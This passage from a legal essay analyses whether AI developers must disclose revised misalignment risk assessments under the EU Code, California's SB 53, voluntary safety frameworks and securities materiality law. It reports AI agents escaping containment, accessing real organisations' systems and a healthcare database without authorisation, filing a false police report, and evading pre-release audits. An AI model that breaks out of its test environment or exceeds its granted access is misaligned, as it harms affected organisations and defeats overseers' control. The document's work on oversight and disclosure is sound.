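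The Code gives several examples of such grounds. A condition described in advance may have been met, the model may have gained new capabilities or uses, or a serious incident or near miss may have involved the model or a similar one. Developments may also have undermined the validity of the developer's tests, or there may be other reasons to think that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. The last two grounds can apply without a new model or any harm. They fit the summer of 2026 quite well, because Anthropic learned then that its pre-release audits could miss severe misalignment.

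The duty under the Code also depends on whether there are reasonable grounds for the belief, not on whether the developer announces that it has changed its mind. A company that receives strong contrary evidence and leaves its report unchanged could therefore be in breach. This makes the Code the only regime discussed here that plainly covers an assessment that should have changed but did not.

The Code's test concerns the developer's justification for considering the risk acceptable, rather than whether a rating has changed. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August while continuing to deploy its models, so it apparently still thought the risk acceptable. If the justification for that conclusion relied heavily on tests that had since proved unreliable, a developer should update its report even if it still considers the risk acceptable. If an assessment gets slightly worse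 but the original reasons still comfortably support the conclusion, the developer can probably wait. It must still send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) haven't changed.

The developer has a "reasonable" time to complete the update and then five business days to give it to the AI Office. The first period, when teams gather evidence and argue about what it means, has no fixed length. A developer that took three months over the analysis would have to defend that as reasonable, though it might succeed if the experiments were hard.

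The AI Office normally receives the full, unredacted report. The public gets a summary only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer can remove sensitive material from it. The AI Office might therefore know that a developer had withdrawn its earlier reasoning while customers were still reading the original system card. The Code is also weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because a model report is due when a model goes on the European market.

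SB 53 requires a large developer to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. If the developer has made a new assessment of an internal model, the next summary should include it, whether or not the model has changed. But the rule covers only risk from internal use, so it doesn't apply to a changed view of what could happen when customers use the model.

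The act is unclear about whether a developer must report a changed assessment between scheduled summaries. A developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one if it communicates that schedule in writing "with written updates, as appropriate". Those updates could be revisions to the assessment or just changes to the schedule. Only the first reading creates some duty to report a changed judgment early, and even then "as appropriate" leaves the developer a good deal of discretion.

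The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need the information. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. The act does not require a similar report on internal-use assessments. Pao and colleagues describe a comparable confidential summary in New York, so from January two states will receive summaries that the public cannot read.

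### Misleading statements and confidential records

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. This ban is the part of the act closest to securities law, and it covers documents that no AI law requires, such as a voluntary risk report. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

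The wording fits poorly with an assessment that was honest when published but has since gone out of date. A developer "shall not make" a misleading statement, which most naturally refers to the moment of publication. The exception also depends on whether the statement was reasonable when the company made it. The Attorney General could argue that a company continues to make a rating by keeping it on its website, but nothing in the text clearly supports this.

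Anthropic's policy did not require its August 14 report to consider the summer's incidents, because the company found them after the coverage date. But if it had published a rating of "very low" that day without mentioning them, the rating would have been a new statement, and the company would have struggled to show that it was reasonable. The ban therefore strengthens any schedule of regular reports by making it risky to repeat an old assessment, though it doesn't force a company to reopen one early.

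The contractor filter gap made part of Anthropic's February report wrong from the start, which raises the question of good faith. The exception would probably apply if nobody responsible for the report knew about the gap and the company had checked its systems with reasonable care. If someone did know, the company would find the exception much harder to rely on.

Confidential reports can affect what a company may safely say in public. Pao and colleagues give the example of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account came out only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. When investors sued, the court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record, and in March 2025 allowed key claims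 to proceed. Investors could use a confidential risk summary that contradicts a public rating in the same way, if they ever obtained it.

Employees may revise their assessment of a risk before the company does. SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Connecticut's new S.B. 5, as Pao and colleagues describe it, also requires quarterly summaries of such reports for the company's leadership. These rules can get a worried researcher's view to people who can act on it, but they don't require the company to publish anything.

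### What Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies mainly on scheduled reports. A changed judgment should appear in the next risk report, because each report gives an overall assessment of risk. The longest wait is about seven months, when the judgment changes just after a report's coverage date. The company may publish that report up to 30 days after the coverage date without guaranteeing that it includes the new information, and the next report is due up to six months after publication.

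The policy has two exceptions to this schedule. The first covers new models, and applies when Anthropic publicly deploys one that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second looks more promising because a judgment triggers it. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internally deployed model within 30 days of determining that the model poses risks, from misalignment or automated research, that "significantly exceed those of all models for which we have publicly analyzed such risks".

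Suppose Anthropic publishes an analysis of a model and later finds that the model is much more dangerous than it thought. Read literally, the 30-day rule doesn't apply, because the model is now one of those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, and a model cannot be riskier than itself. The rule could be read more broadly, as comparing what Anthropic now believes with what it previously published. That would fit the rule's purpose, and the policy does mention analyses that "change prior analyses". But the rule's wording compares the risks of models, so a company that wanted to wait for its next scheduled report would have the better textual argument.

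The wording also makes it harder for a new model to trigger the rule as Anthropic's view of its existing models worsens, an effect the company may not have intended. If Anthropic has publicly rated an old model's risk at 1 on some scale and a new internal model turns out to be a 3, that is a significant increase, and the company must publish an analysis within 30 days. But if it privately decides before assessing the new model that the old one was really a 3 as well, the new model no longer exceeds the old one, and the rule doesn't apply to either.

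For example, if Anthropic had grown more worried in October about Model 2, the unreleased model it disclosed in August, the 30-day rule would probably not have required the company to tell the public, as long as the August report had already analysed the relevant risks. The next risk report is not due until mid-February 2027.

The policy covers changes in safeguards more clearly. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy deviations from the practices described in a risk report, even temporary ones, generally in the next report. It also promises to look back at changes in its safeguards, decisions to deploy certain models internally, and goals it missed or changed. This list does not include revisions to its own earlier ratings. Readers may have to compare two reports to see what has changed, and changes in definitions between the 2026 reports made that hard.

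A finding that Anthropic's models had crossed its threshold for automated research could make an outside review of its next risk report mandatory, but would not by itself trigger an immediate announcement. For a mandatory review, Anthropic would share the report with reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The process is fairly demanding, but it starts with the report, so it doesn't make the report come sooner.

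Nobody can fine Anthropic simply for missing these deadlines. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, but Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. Its promises about timing are therefore enforceable under that part of the act only if it repeats them in those documents. This gives developers a reason to avoid writing a strict rule on changed judgments into their official frameworks, because the state could then enforce what had been a voluntary promise, at $1 million per violation.

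Anthropic can also change the policy, and it issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the date it takes effect.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the White House accord

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework. Both focus on dangerous capabilities, and neither commits its company to a periodic public report like Anthropic's.

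In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI commits to assessing new frontier models before release. The commitment covers an existing model only if OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys the model, such as by letting customers train it further, and the change means that earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI promises to publish its results for major deployments, but it sets no deadline for telling the public that it has changed its assessment of a model already in use.

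Google DeepMind's September 2025 version provides for a risk assessment when the company first deploys a new frontier model externally, and again for later versions of that model that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The company also aims to inform the relevant government authorities if a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This could cover a judgment formed after release, since it isn't limited to new models. But it is an aim with no fixed deadline, and the information would go to governments.

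Anthropic's policy is therefore the most useful of the three to outsiders who want to know whether an assessment has changed, because it at least sets a date by which the current view must appear. Under either of the other frameworks, they could wait until the next major release and still not learn what the company now thinks of the previous model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, may add some outside checking. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor might notice that a company's internal view no longer matched its published one, but these deadlines are for setting up the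 system, not for reporting a changed assessment.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group believed OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the act, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The dispute was about whether the company had followed its framework for a new model, not about a changed assessment of an old one.

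State officials became much more active after the attack on Hugging Face. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24 (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

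California sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 is still relevant because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices, which lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. The state may have chosen these statutes partly for their remedies, since SB 53 provides for civil penalties and the state also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

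The complaint does accuse OpenAI of misleading people. It alleges that the company repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it failed to follow its internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. This resembles a claim about an outdated assessment. If OpenAI kept describing its containment as secure despite evidence that it was failing, its statements became less accurate as the evidence grew. But the state's main argument is that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment flawed, which would make the assurances misleading from the start.

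California's allegations about missing disclosure concern OpenAI's answers to the state's investigators. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and of answering subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The complaint's opening allegations do not include a claim that OpenAI missed a statutory reporting deadline or failed to publish a revised risk assessment on time.

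According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable on its own only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report most of these events, even though together they could be strong grounds for revising an assessment. In response to the suit, OpenAI said that it was working on the problem of misaligned models and that the case targeted something "every major AI lab" faced, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

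Several nonprofits have also sued, this time naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes further incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, and the plaintiffs are asking for a court order instead of money. No court appears to have decided yet whether a developer breaks any of these laws by leaving an old assessment in place after its view has changed.

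## Materiality: how large a change has to be

A duty to publish changed assessments needs some minimum size of change, or developers would have to report every small adjustment to their estimates. Securities law's test for this is materiality, which the Supreme Court developed mainly in three cases, about a takeover, a concealed merger negotiation and a cold remedy. These cases settle more questions about AI risk ratings than you might expect, although none of them involved anything similar.

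### What counts as important

The basic definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries, and National's nominees held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The board then approved selling all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's securities. The two companies recommended the deal to shareholders in a proxy statement, the document that explains what shareholders are voting on. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. The statement also left out that an investment bank that considered the deal fair had valued National's warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, at about $3.50 each when they were trading at $5.25.

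The Court of Appeals sided with Northway. It treated as material "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important", and it calculated that the lower value for the warrants cut the apparent premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%. The Supreme Court reversed. It thought "might" set the bar too low and would lead companies afraid of lawsuits to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's own test, a fact left out of a proxy statement is material if reasonable shareholders would in all likelihood have given it real weight when voting, even if it wouldn't have changed their vote. The Court also described this as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think the fact significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

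Because TSC and National had prominently disclosed the 34% stake and the five board seats, the Court could not say that the chairman's identity obviously added anything important to the total mix, and it left the question for a trial. A developer that raises a risk rating after an incident it has already described publicly could make a similar argument.

The Court also considered facts that point towards an uncertain conclusion, as evidence of misalignment usually does. It was unclear whether National controlled TSC, but the Court wrote that leaving out the stake and the board seats would have made the proxy statement misleading either way. It would not let the companies' own doubts count against disclosing facts "so obviously suggestive of control". By analogy, a developer that can't decide whether an incident shows misalignment might still have to disclose what the model did.

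In the dispute over the warrants, the companies had reported the bank's favourable opinion, but the Court refused to assume that shareholders would look only at its "bottom line" and ignore the reasons behind it. A risk rating is also a bottom line, so the new concerns behind Anthropic's April 2026 rating could be material even though the rating's main words hardly changed.

### Events that may never happen

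A misalignment rating is about something that will probably not happen, so the merger talks in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) are a closer comparison than the definite proposal TSC's shareholders were voting on. In September 1976 Basic began discussing a merger with a larger company, Combustion Engineering. Over the next two years it issued three public statements denying that it was in talks or that it knew of any development to explain the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial, some for little more than $20 a share, sued.

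Basic wanted a clear rule that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides have agreed on price and structure. Supporters of this rule argued that early talks often collapse, so news of them could mislead investors, that secrecy helps negotiations, and that companies need a rule they can easily follow. The Court rejected all three arguments. It thought investors could understand that a merger might fall through, and it quoted another court's remark that the first argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". It reasoned that secrecy might affect whether a company has a duty to disclose information, but not whether investors would find that information important. It also reasoned that being easy to apply does not justify a rule that leaves out information investors would care about.

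AI developers have similar reasons for holding back an early worry about a model. The worry may prove unfounded, and the details could help competitors or attackers. These may be good reasons not to publish, but under *Basic* they don't make the worry immaterial. Companies don't always have to disclose material information, though. As Reichertz notes in *A MATRIXX Revolution, Part II*, they can control much of what they have to disclose by controlling what they say.

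The Court adopted a balancing test from an earlier appeals court decision instead of drawing a clear line. The materiality of an uncertain event depends on "the indicated probability that the event will occur" and its "anticipated magnitude" for the company. Judge Henry Friendly had written that being bought in a merger is the largest event possible for a small company, "to wit, its death". Talks about such a merger can therefore become material while they are still likely to fail. To estimate the probability, a court looks at what senior people have done, such as passing board resolutions, instructing investment bankers or negotiating directly.

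The Court of Appeals had held that once Basic denied the talks, they became material because they made the denial untrue. The Supreme Court also rejected this rule, reasoning that a false statement about something insignificant does not make it material. So a published rating of "very low" would not make every later doubt material simply because the doubt is inconsistent with it.

The Court said in a footnote that it was not addressing other kinds of speculative information, such as earnings forecasts. That leaves some room to argue about whether the balance applies to a safety rating. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless treats the balance as part of the general definition of materiality, and observes that people who study AI risk think in much the same way.

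### A worked example

Suppose an AI company believes there is a 1% chance that misalignment will force it to withdraw its main model within a year, and that the withdrawal would destroy 30% of the company's value. New evidence then raises the chance to 3%. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the old and new probabilities, $L$ is the share of value lost and $V$ is the value of the company, the rise in the expected loss is:

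$$(p_1 - p_0) \times L \times V = (0.03 - 0.01) \times 0.30 \times V = 0.006\,V$$

The expected loss has risen by 0.6 percentage points, from 0.3% of the company's value to 0.9%. The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and for a company of that size the rise would be $10.5 billion. The probabilities and the 30% loss are invented for illustration and are not estimates for Anthropic.

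The $10.5 billion is about an eighth of what Anthropic raised in its record share offering, but only about 58 cents, or 0.6%, of a $97 share. Someone deciding whether to buy a share will care more about the percentage than the total, and a 0.6% change could easily go unnoticed in a normal day's trading. On the first day alone, the price rose by around 17%. But the chance of losing nearly a third of the investment has tripled, and an investor who is especially worried about large losses may consider that more important than a 0.6% average loss.

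The law doesn't set a number for how large a change has to be. The Supreme Court quoted an advisory committee's warning that it is "not possible to translate this into a numerical formula". Even exact figures may not settle whether something is material. In *TSC*, shareholders could have calculated a premium of 27% on their preferred shares from the prices in the proxy statement, while the companies' own assumptions gave 19%. The Court still thought a trial should decide whether the difference was material. The calculation is useful mainly because people doing it have to state which probability has changed, by how much, and what the company would lose.

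### Ratings without numbers

Anthropic has not said what probabilities "very low" and "low" stand for. Suppose that the risk tripled between the two ratings, and that a forced withdrawal would again cost 30% of the company's value:

| Chance of withdrawal before | Chance after | Rise in expected loss, as a share of value | Rise at a value of $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.06% | $1.05 billion |
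| 1% | 3% | 0.6% | $10.5 billion |
| 5% | 15% | 3% | $52.5 billion |

A careful person could describe any of these rows as a change from "very low" to "low", but the last rise is 50 times the first. There is also no reason to assume the risk tripled. It might have risen by a fifth and just crossed the boundary between the two words, or it might have risen tenfold.

The rating also leaves out the withdrawals, lawsuits and lost customers in the calculation, because it covers only catastrophes. To estimate an expected loss from the rating, an investor would have to guess how regulators and customers would respond to lesser failures, since the rating has no information about that.

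For some risks, investors have even less to work with. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's reconstruction on the forum LessWrong, covers only misalignment, one of the three catastrophic risks in Anthropic's August report. The post says this is because Anthropic set out its argument much more formally for misalignment than for automated research or for chemical and biological weapons. An investor who wanted to put numbers on those two risks would first have to build most of the model.

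Developers could publish numerical ranges instead of words, which would rule out some rows of the table. But the numbers would come from the same uncertain judgments, and a range such as "1% to 3%" may look more reliable than it is.

### Weak evidence

Poor evidence about how likely a risk is doesn't excuse a company from disclosing it. Matrixx Initiatives sold a cold remedy called Zicam, and the nasal version brought in 70% of the company's product revenue, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. Matrixx received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell, but did not tell investors. Shareholders sued after news of the possible link came out. Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant, meaning that the loss of smell might have been due to chance.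 A district court agreed and dismissed the case, but an appeals court reversed the dismissal, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*.

In March 2011 the Supreme Court voted 9–0 to let the suit continue (SCOTUSblog, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the materiality of such reports "cannot be reduced to a bright-line rule" (quoted in the ABA Journal's *Investor Suit over Disclosure of Zicam Side Effects Gets Green Light*). Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* points out that the Court only had to decide whether investors would have found the reports significant, not whether Zicam caused the loss of smell.

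The existence of the reports alone would not have been enough, because some users of any popular medicine will fall ill for unrelated reasons. "Something more" is necessary, and it can come from "the source, content, and context of the reports", according to FDA Law Blog's *Adverse Event Reports Might or Might Not be Material Information to Investors*. Matrixx's shareholders alleged that the company had told the market that Zicam was safe and that its revenue would rise dramatically, while it knew of both the reports and lawsuits over its most important product. Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality* explains that these allegations were enough at that early stage, before anyone had proved them.

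The decision fits the cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic quite well. Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in only about one in 23,500 test runs, but it could not have called the incidents immaterial just because they were rare. The evidence came from the company's own records, the incidents involved real organisations' systems, and Anthropic was then publishing a rating of "very low". Its models are also even more central to its business than Zicam was to Matrixx. But Zicam's users reported harm from normal use, whereas Anthropic's incidents happened in tests it had misconfigured, so the threat to sales was less direct.

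The decision did not give companies a clear rule. Brecher's critical law journal note, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, describes it as throwing them "off the scent" of a definition of materiality. An AI developer's lawyers would probably have an even stronger complaint, since drug companies at least have a long record of how adverse event reports tend to turn out.

### More uncertainty with the same best guess

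A developer can become less sure of its assessment without changing its best guess. Consider the company from the worked example again, and suppose it was confident that the chance of a forced withdrawal was 1%. It then learns that its tests can miss severe misalignment. It still thinks 1% is the most likely figure, but allows a one-in-ten chance that the tests are badly wrong and the true figure is 20%. The average is now:

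$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

The expected loss has risen by 0.57% of the company's value, or about $10 billion at the same valuation. That is almost as much as it rose when the best guess went from 1% to 3%. A company that reports only its best guess can honestly say that nothing has changed, so a disclosure rule should not depend on the best guess alone. The August rating may have been such a case, since learning that tests can miss serious problems mostly adds to the upper end of the range.

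More uncertainty doesn't always raise the average, though. If the company comes to think the figure is equally likely to be close to zero or 2%, the average is still 1%, and a strict calculation of probability times magnitude would show no change in the expected loss. An investor might still want to know, since the next round of tests could double the estimate or nearly eliminate it. The "total mix" is broad enough to include this kind of information, but the case would be harder to win.

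### Is a move from "very low" to "low" material?

The argument that it is material could go like this:

1. The new label reflects a real change in the developer's judgment.
2. The risk could cost shareholders a large part of their investment.
3. The probability has changed enough to matter, given the size of that loss.
4. The new rating adds to what investors already know.
5. Investors take this kind of information into account.
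6. So there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the change important.

Anthropic raised the August rating because of the cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported, so the company had probably become more worried. The main objection to treating a new label as a new judgment is that Anthropic has changed its labels and definitions for other reasons at other times, as in the system card it corrected in June 2026.

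It is less obvious that the rated risk would cause shareholders large losses that they could avoid. In a global catastrophe, most of an investor's other assets would lose value too, so selling Anthropic's shares would offer little protection. An investor who thinks only about money might reasonably ignore the most extreme outcomes, and most of the harm would fall on other people. The argument is stronger for smaller failures with the same cause. A model that breaks into other companies' systems could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or the model's forced withdrawal, and California has already sued OpenAI over an attack by its agents. Such failures probably would cause large losses that shareholders could avoid, but the rating doesn't measure them directly.

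The claim about probability is the weakest part of the argument. Without numbers, a rise from "very low" to "low" may be too small to matter even for a very large loss, and the Court in *TSC* rejected a test that a mere possibility of importance could satisfy. A court could instead look at what the company did, as courts do with merger talks. Anthropic's pause in outside cybersecurity testing suggests it took the problem seriously, but it also kept its existing models on the market, so the evidence from its conduct is mixed.

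The August rating change probably gave investors new information, even though Anthropic had described the first three incidents two weeks earlier. That description resembles the disclosure of the 34% stake in *TSC*, which made the other facts about control less important. But in July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures. The August rating showed that the company with the best access to the evidence had become more concerned about misalignment, which an outsider could not have worked out from the incidents alone.

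Investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock three months later, when the "low" rating was public, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that they don't care about the rating. They may have known about the risk and offered a lower price because of it, and a fact can be material without changing anyone's decision. Nobody can measure how the market reacted in August, because the shares were not yet trading. More generally, as Strauss and colleagues note, share prices can't reveal inadequate disclosure, since they reflect only the information that investors already have.

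Strauss and colleagues would probably still exclude a rating change alone from their proposed regime. They want AI companies to report effects on "operations, customers, or financial results", and explicitly prefer this to reporting on abstract capabilities. Their examples of material incidents include major outages, systematic model failures and errors that force a company to compensate or help many customers. A test based on such effects would be easier to apply than one based on ratings. But it is in tension with *Basic*, which they also cite, because under that decision an event can be material before it affects the business, even if it never happens.

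On balance, the change of label alone makes a weak case for materiality, mainly because nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the probability changed. The case is much stronger with the reasons for the change, which included real victims and evidence that the company's tests could miss serious misalignment. A court would consider all of this together and might well leave the decision to a jury, because under *TSC* a judge can find an omission material without a trial only if reasonable people could not disagree.

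### Asking a safety researcher instead

Much of the difficulty comes from having to translate a safety judgment into a possible loss for shareholders. A disclosure rule could avoid this by judging importance from the viewpoint of someone other than an investor. Anthropic's policy already contains a test of this kind for redactions. A risk report is "significantly redacted" if the public version omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in evaluating the overall risk, to the point that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The wording is very close to the *TSC* standard, including the use of "would" rather than "might".

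| | Reasonable investor | Reasonable external safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Supreme Court decisions since 1976 | Anthropic's voluntary policy |
| What the reader is deciding | How to vote, or whether to buy or sell | How high the overall risk is |
| Threshold | A substantial likelihood that the reader would consider the fact important | The reader would consider it important, and could not properly judge the conclusions without it |
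| Who applies the test | A court, often with a jury | Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Current use | False or incomplete statements to investors | Redactions from a risk report that covers highly capable models |
| Consequence | Damages or penalties, if the rest of the claim succeeds | An outside review becomes mandatory |

The test would need some adapting, because Anthropic uses it to compare two versions of one report rather than an old assessment with a new one. One possible wording is that a change is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable external safety researcher who has read the last published assessment would consider the change important to evaluating the overall risk.

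This would make several of the hard cases easier. The researcher doesn't need to know what a forced withdrawal would cost, or whether regulators would order one. A loss of confidence in the tests would count even if the best guess and the average stayed the same, because a researcher has to know how far to trust the tests. Anthropic's private view that AI might already have doubled its pace of research would probably count too, because it was directly relevant to a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, even though it had no immediate effect on the accounts. On the other hand, a long outage that drove away customers could be very important to an investor but of almost no use to a safety researcher.

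Experts also judge the length of a disclosure differently. The Supreme Court worried about burying shareholders in trivial information, and few investors will read a 186-page risk report. Mowshowitz read the August report, thought almost all of it was meaningfully new, and was grateful for information that Anthropic had not been obliged to publish. But researchers' interest in detail is also a weakness of the test, because a rule that covered everything they considered important might require far more disclosure than one written for investors. Anthropic's second condition, that readers could not judge the conclusions without the information, would help limit how much had to be disclosed.

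A more serious problem is that nobody has agreed on what a reasonable safety researcher believes. Investors have different views, but courts can assume they all want to make money, and jurors can imagine themselves buying a share. Safety researchers start from very different opinions about how dangerous advanced AI is. A small sign of deception may seem very important to someone who already expects a catastrophe, while someone who doesn't may blame a flawed test, and it would be odd to call either of them unreasonable. Experts can also disagree with a finished assessment, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did with Anthropic's in February.

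Courts deal with similar disagreements about doctors by hearing expert witnesses, but medicine has training requirements, professional bodies and a long history of accepted practice. Anthropic concedes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of risk reports, and describes its own approach as an experiment. The test also has no case law, whereas lawyers advising a company on what a reasonable investor would want can draw on fifty years of decisions since *TSC*.

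A regulator could start by defining the reasonable researcher as someone who meets the policy's requirements for outside reviewers. These reviewers should have significant experience with evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour, know how such evaluations can mislead, and have no financial interest in Anthropic. This definition would exclude people who know little about the subject or profit from the answer, but it would not resolve disagreements among researchers who meet it.

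For now, Anthropic applies the test to itself. A report counts as significantly redacted if the company's responsible scaling officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version and could object, which is some protection. Outsiders have also had a role since the 2025 pilot report, when Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Under the current policy, an outside reviewer must say whether any redactions are "material" to the reviewer's own disagreements with the report. A reviewer who agreed with the conclusions could therefore find nothing material, even if the public version left out most of the evidence.

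Anthropic had concluded that its models were still below the threshold for automated research, so the test could not have required a review of the August report, however much the company had redacted.

Securities law may be able to use safety researchers' judgment without adopting a new test. In *Matrixx*, as Faegre Baker Daniels explain, the Supreme Court reasoned that doctors and regulators sometimes act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so reasonable investors might too. A shareholder could similarly present evidence that safety researchers had changed how they tested a model, or that regulators had opened an inquiry, to show that investors would have wanted to know about a changed assessment. This would work only if the experts' concern was likely to affect the business, however alarming researchers found the assessment.

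## Silence, half-truths and outdated risk factors

A company can lawfully withhold information that any reasonable investor would want, because the United States has no general duty to publish material facts as they arise. It usually has to speak only when a particular rule requires it, such as the rules for annual reports, or when silence would make its own earlier statements misleading. It must also disclose what it knows before using that information to trade in its own shares.

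Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, comes closer to imposing a general duty to disclose. Its listing rules require companies to disclose promptly, except in unusual circumstances, any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares. But the exchange enforces this rule itself, and investors generally can't sue over a breach. An investor who wants compensation for an outdated misalignment assessment will therefore have to base the claim on something the company said.

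### Pure omissions and half-truths

The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) shows how much a company can leave out. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquid fuels, including a heavy oil that was close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5%, starting in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil had declined. Its share price fell 41%.

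Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5. Another SEC rule, Item 303, requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect their revenue or income. Moab argued that investors know about this rule, so a company that leaves out such a trend misleads them even if it says nothing false.

The justices unanimously disagreed. The relevant part of Rule 10b-5 bans false statements and the omission of facts needed to keep "statements made" from misleading. It therefore covers half-truths, in which a company says something true but omits a fact that changes the meaning, but not pure omissions, in which the company says nothing on the subject. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The SEC can still penalise a company that omits a required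 item, and the Court left open whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 might cover pure omissions.

Suppose a developer's researchers privately conclude that a model is much more dangerous than they had believed. If the company has never said anything about the danger, an investor has the same problem as Moab, because pure silence isn't actionable under Rule 10b-5(b). But if the company's website still carries a risk rating of "very low", the investor can argue that the rating is misleading.

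Silence can sometimes mislead by itself. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*, the Court defined a pure omission as silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. When Anthropic published its first account of the cybersecurity incidents on July 30, 2026, it promised to update the post "if any details change". A reader who found no update three weeks later might reasonably have concluded that the account was still accurate. It would be harder to criticise a company for the same silence if it had promised nothing.

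### Errors and changed circumstances

Courts distinguish between statements that were wrong when made and statements that later events made outdated. The duty to correct applies to the first kind. If a company makes a statement about the past or present that it believes, then discovers that the statement was untrue when made, it must correct it within a reasonable time. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, described the duty this way in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995).

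Cummins redesigned its engines to meet new emissions standards, and its warranty costs turned out higher than it had suggested. The shareholder who sued argued that the company should have revised its optimistic statements as the bad news came in. The court refused to recognise a duty to update. It reasoned that Rule 10b-5 concerns whether a statement was misleading when the company made it, and that later events can't change this.

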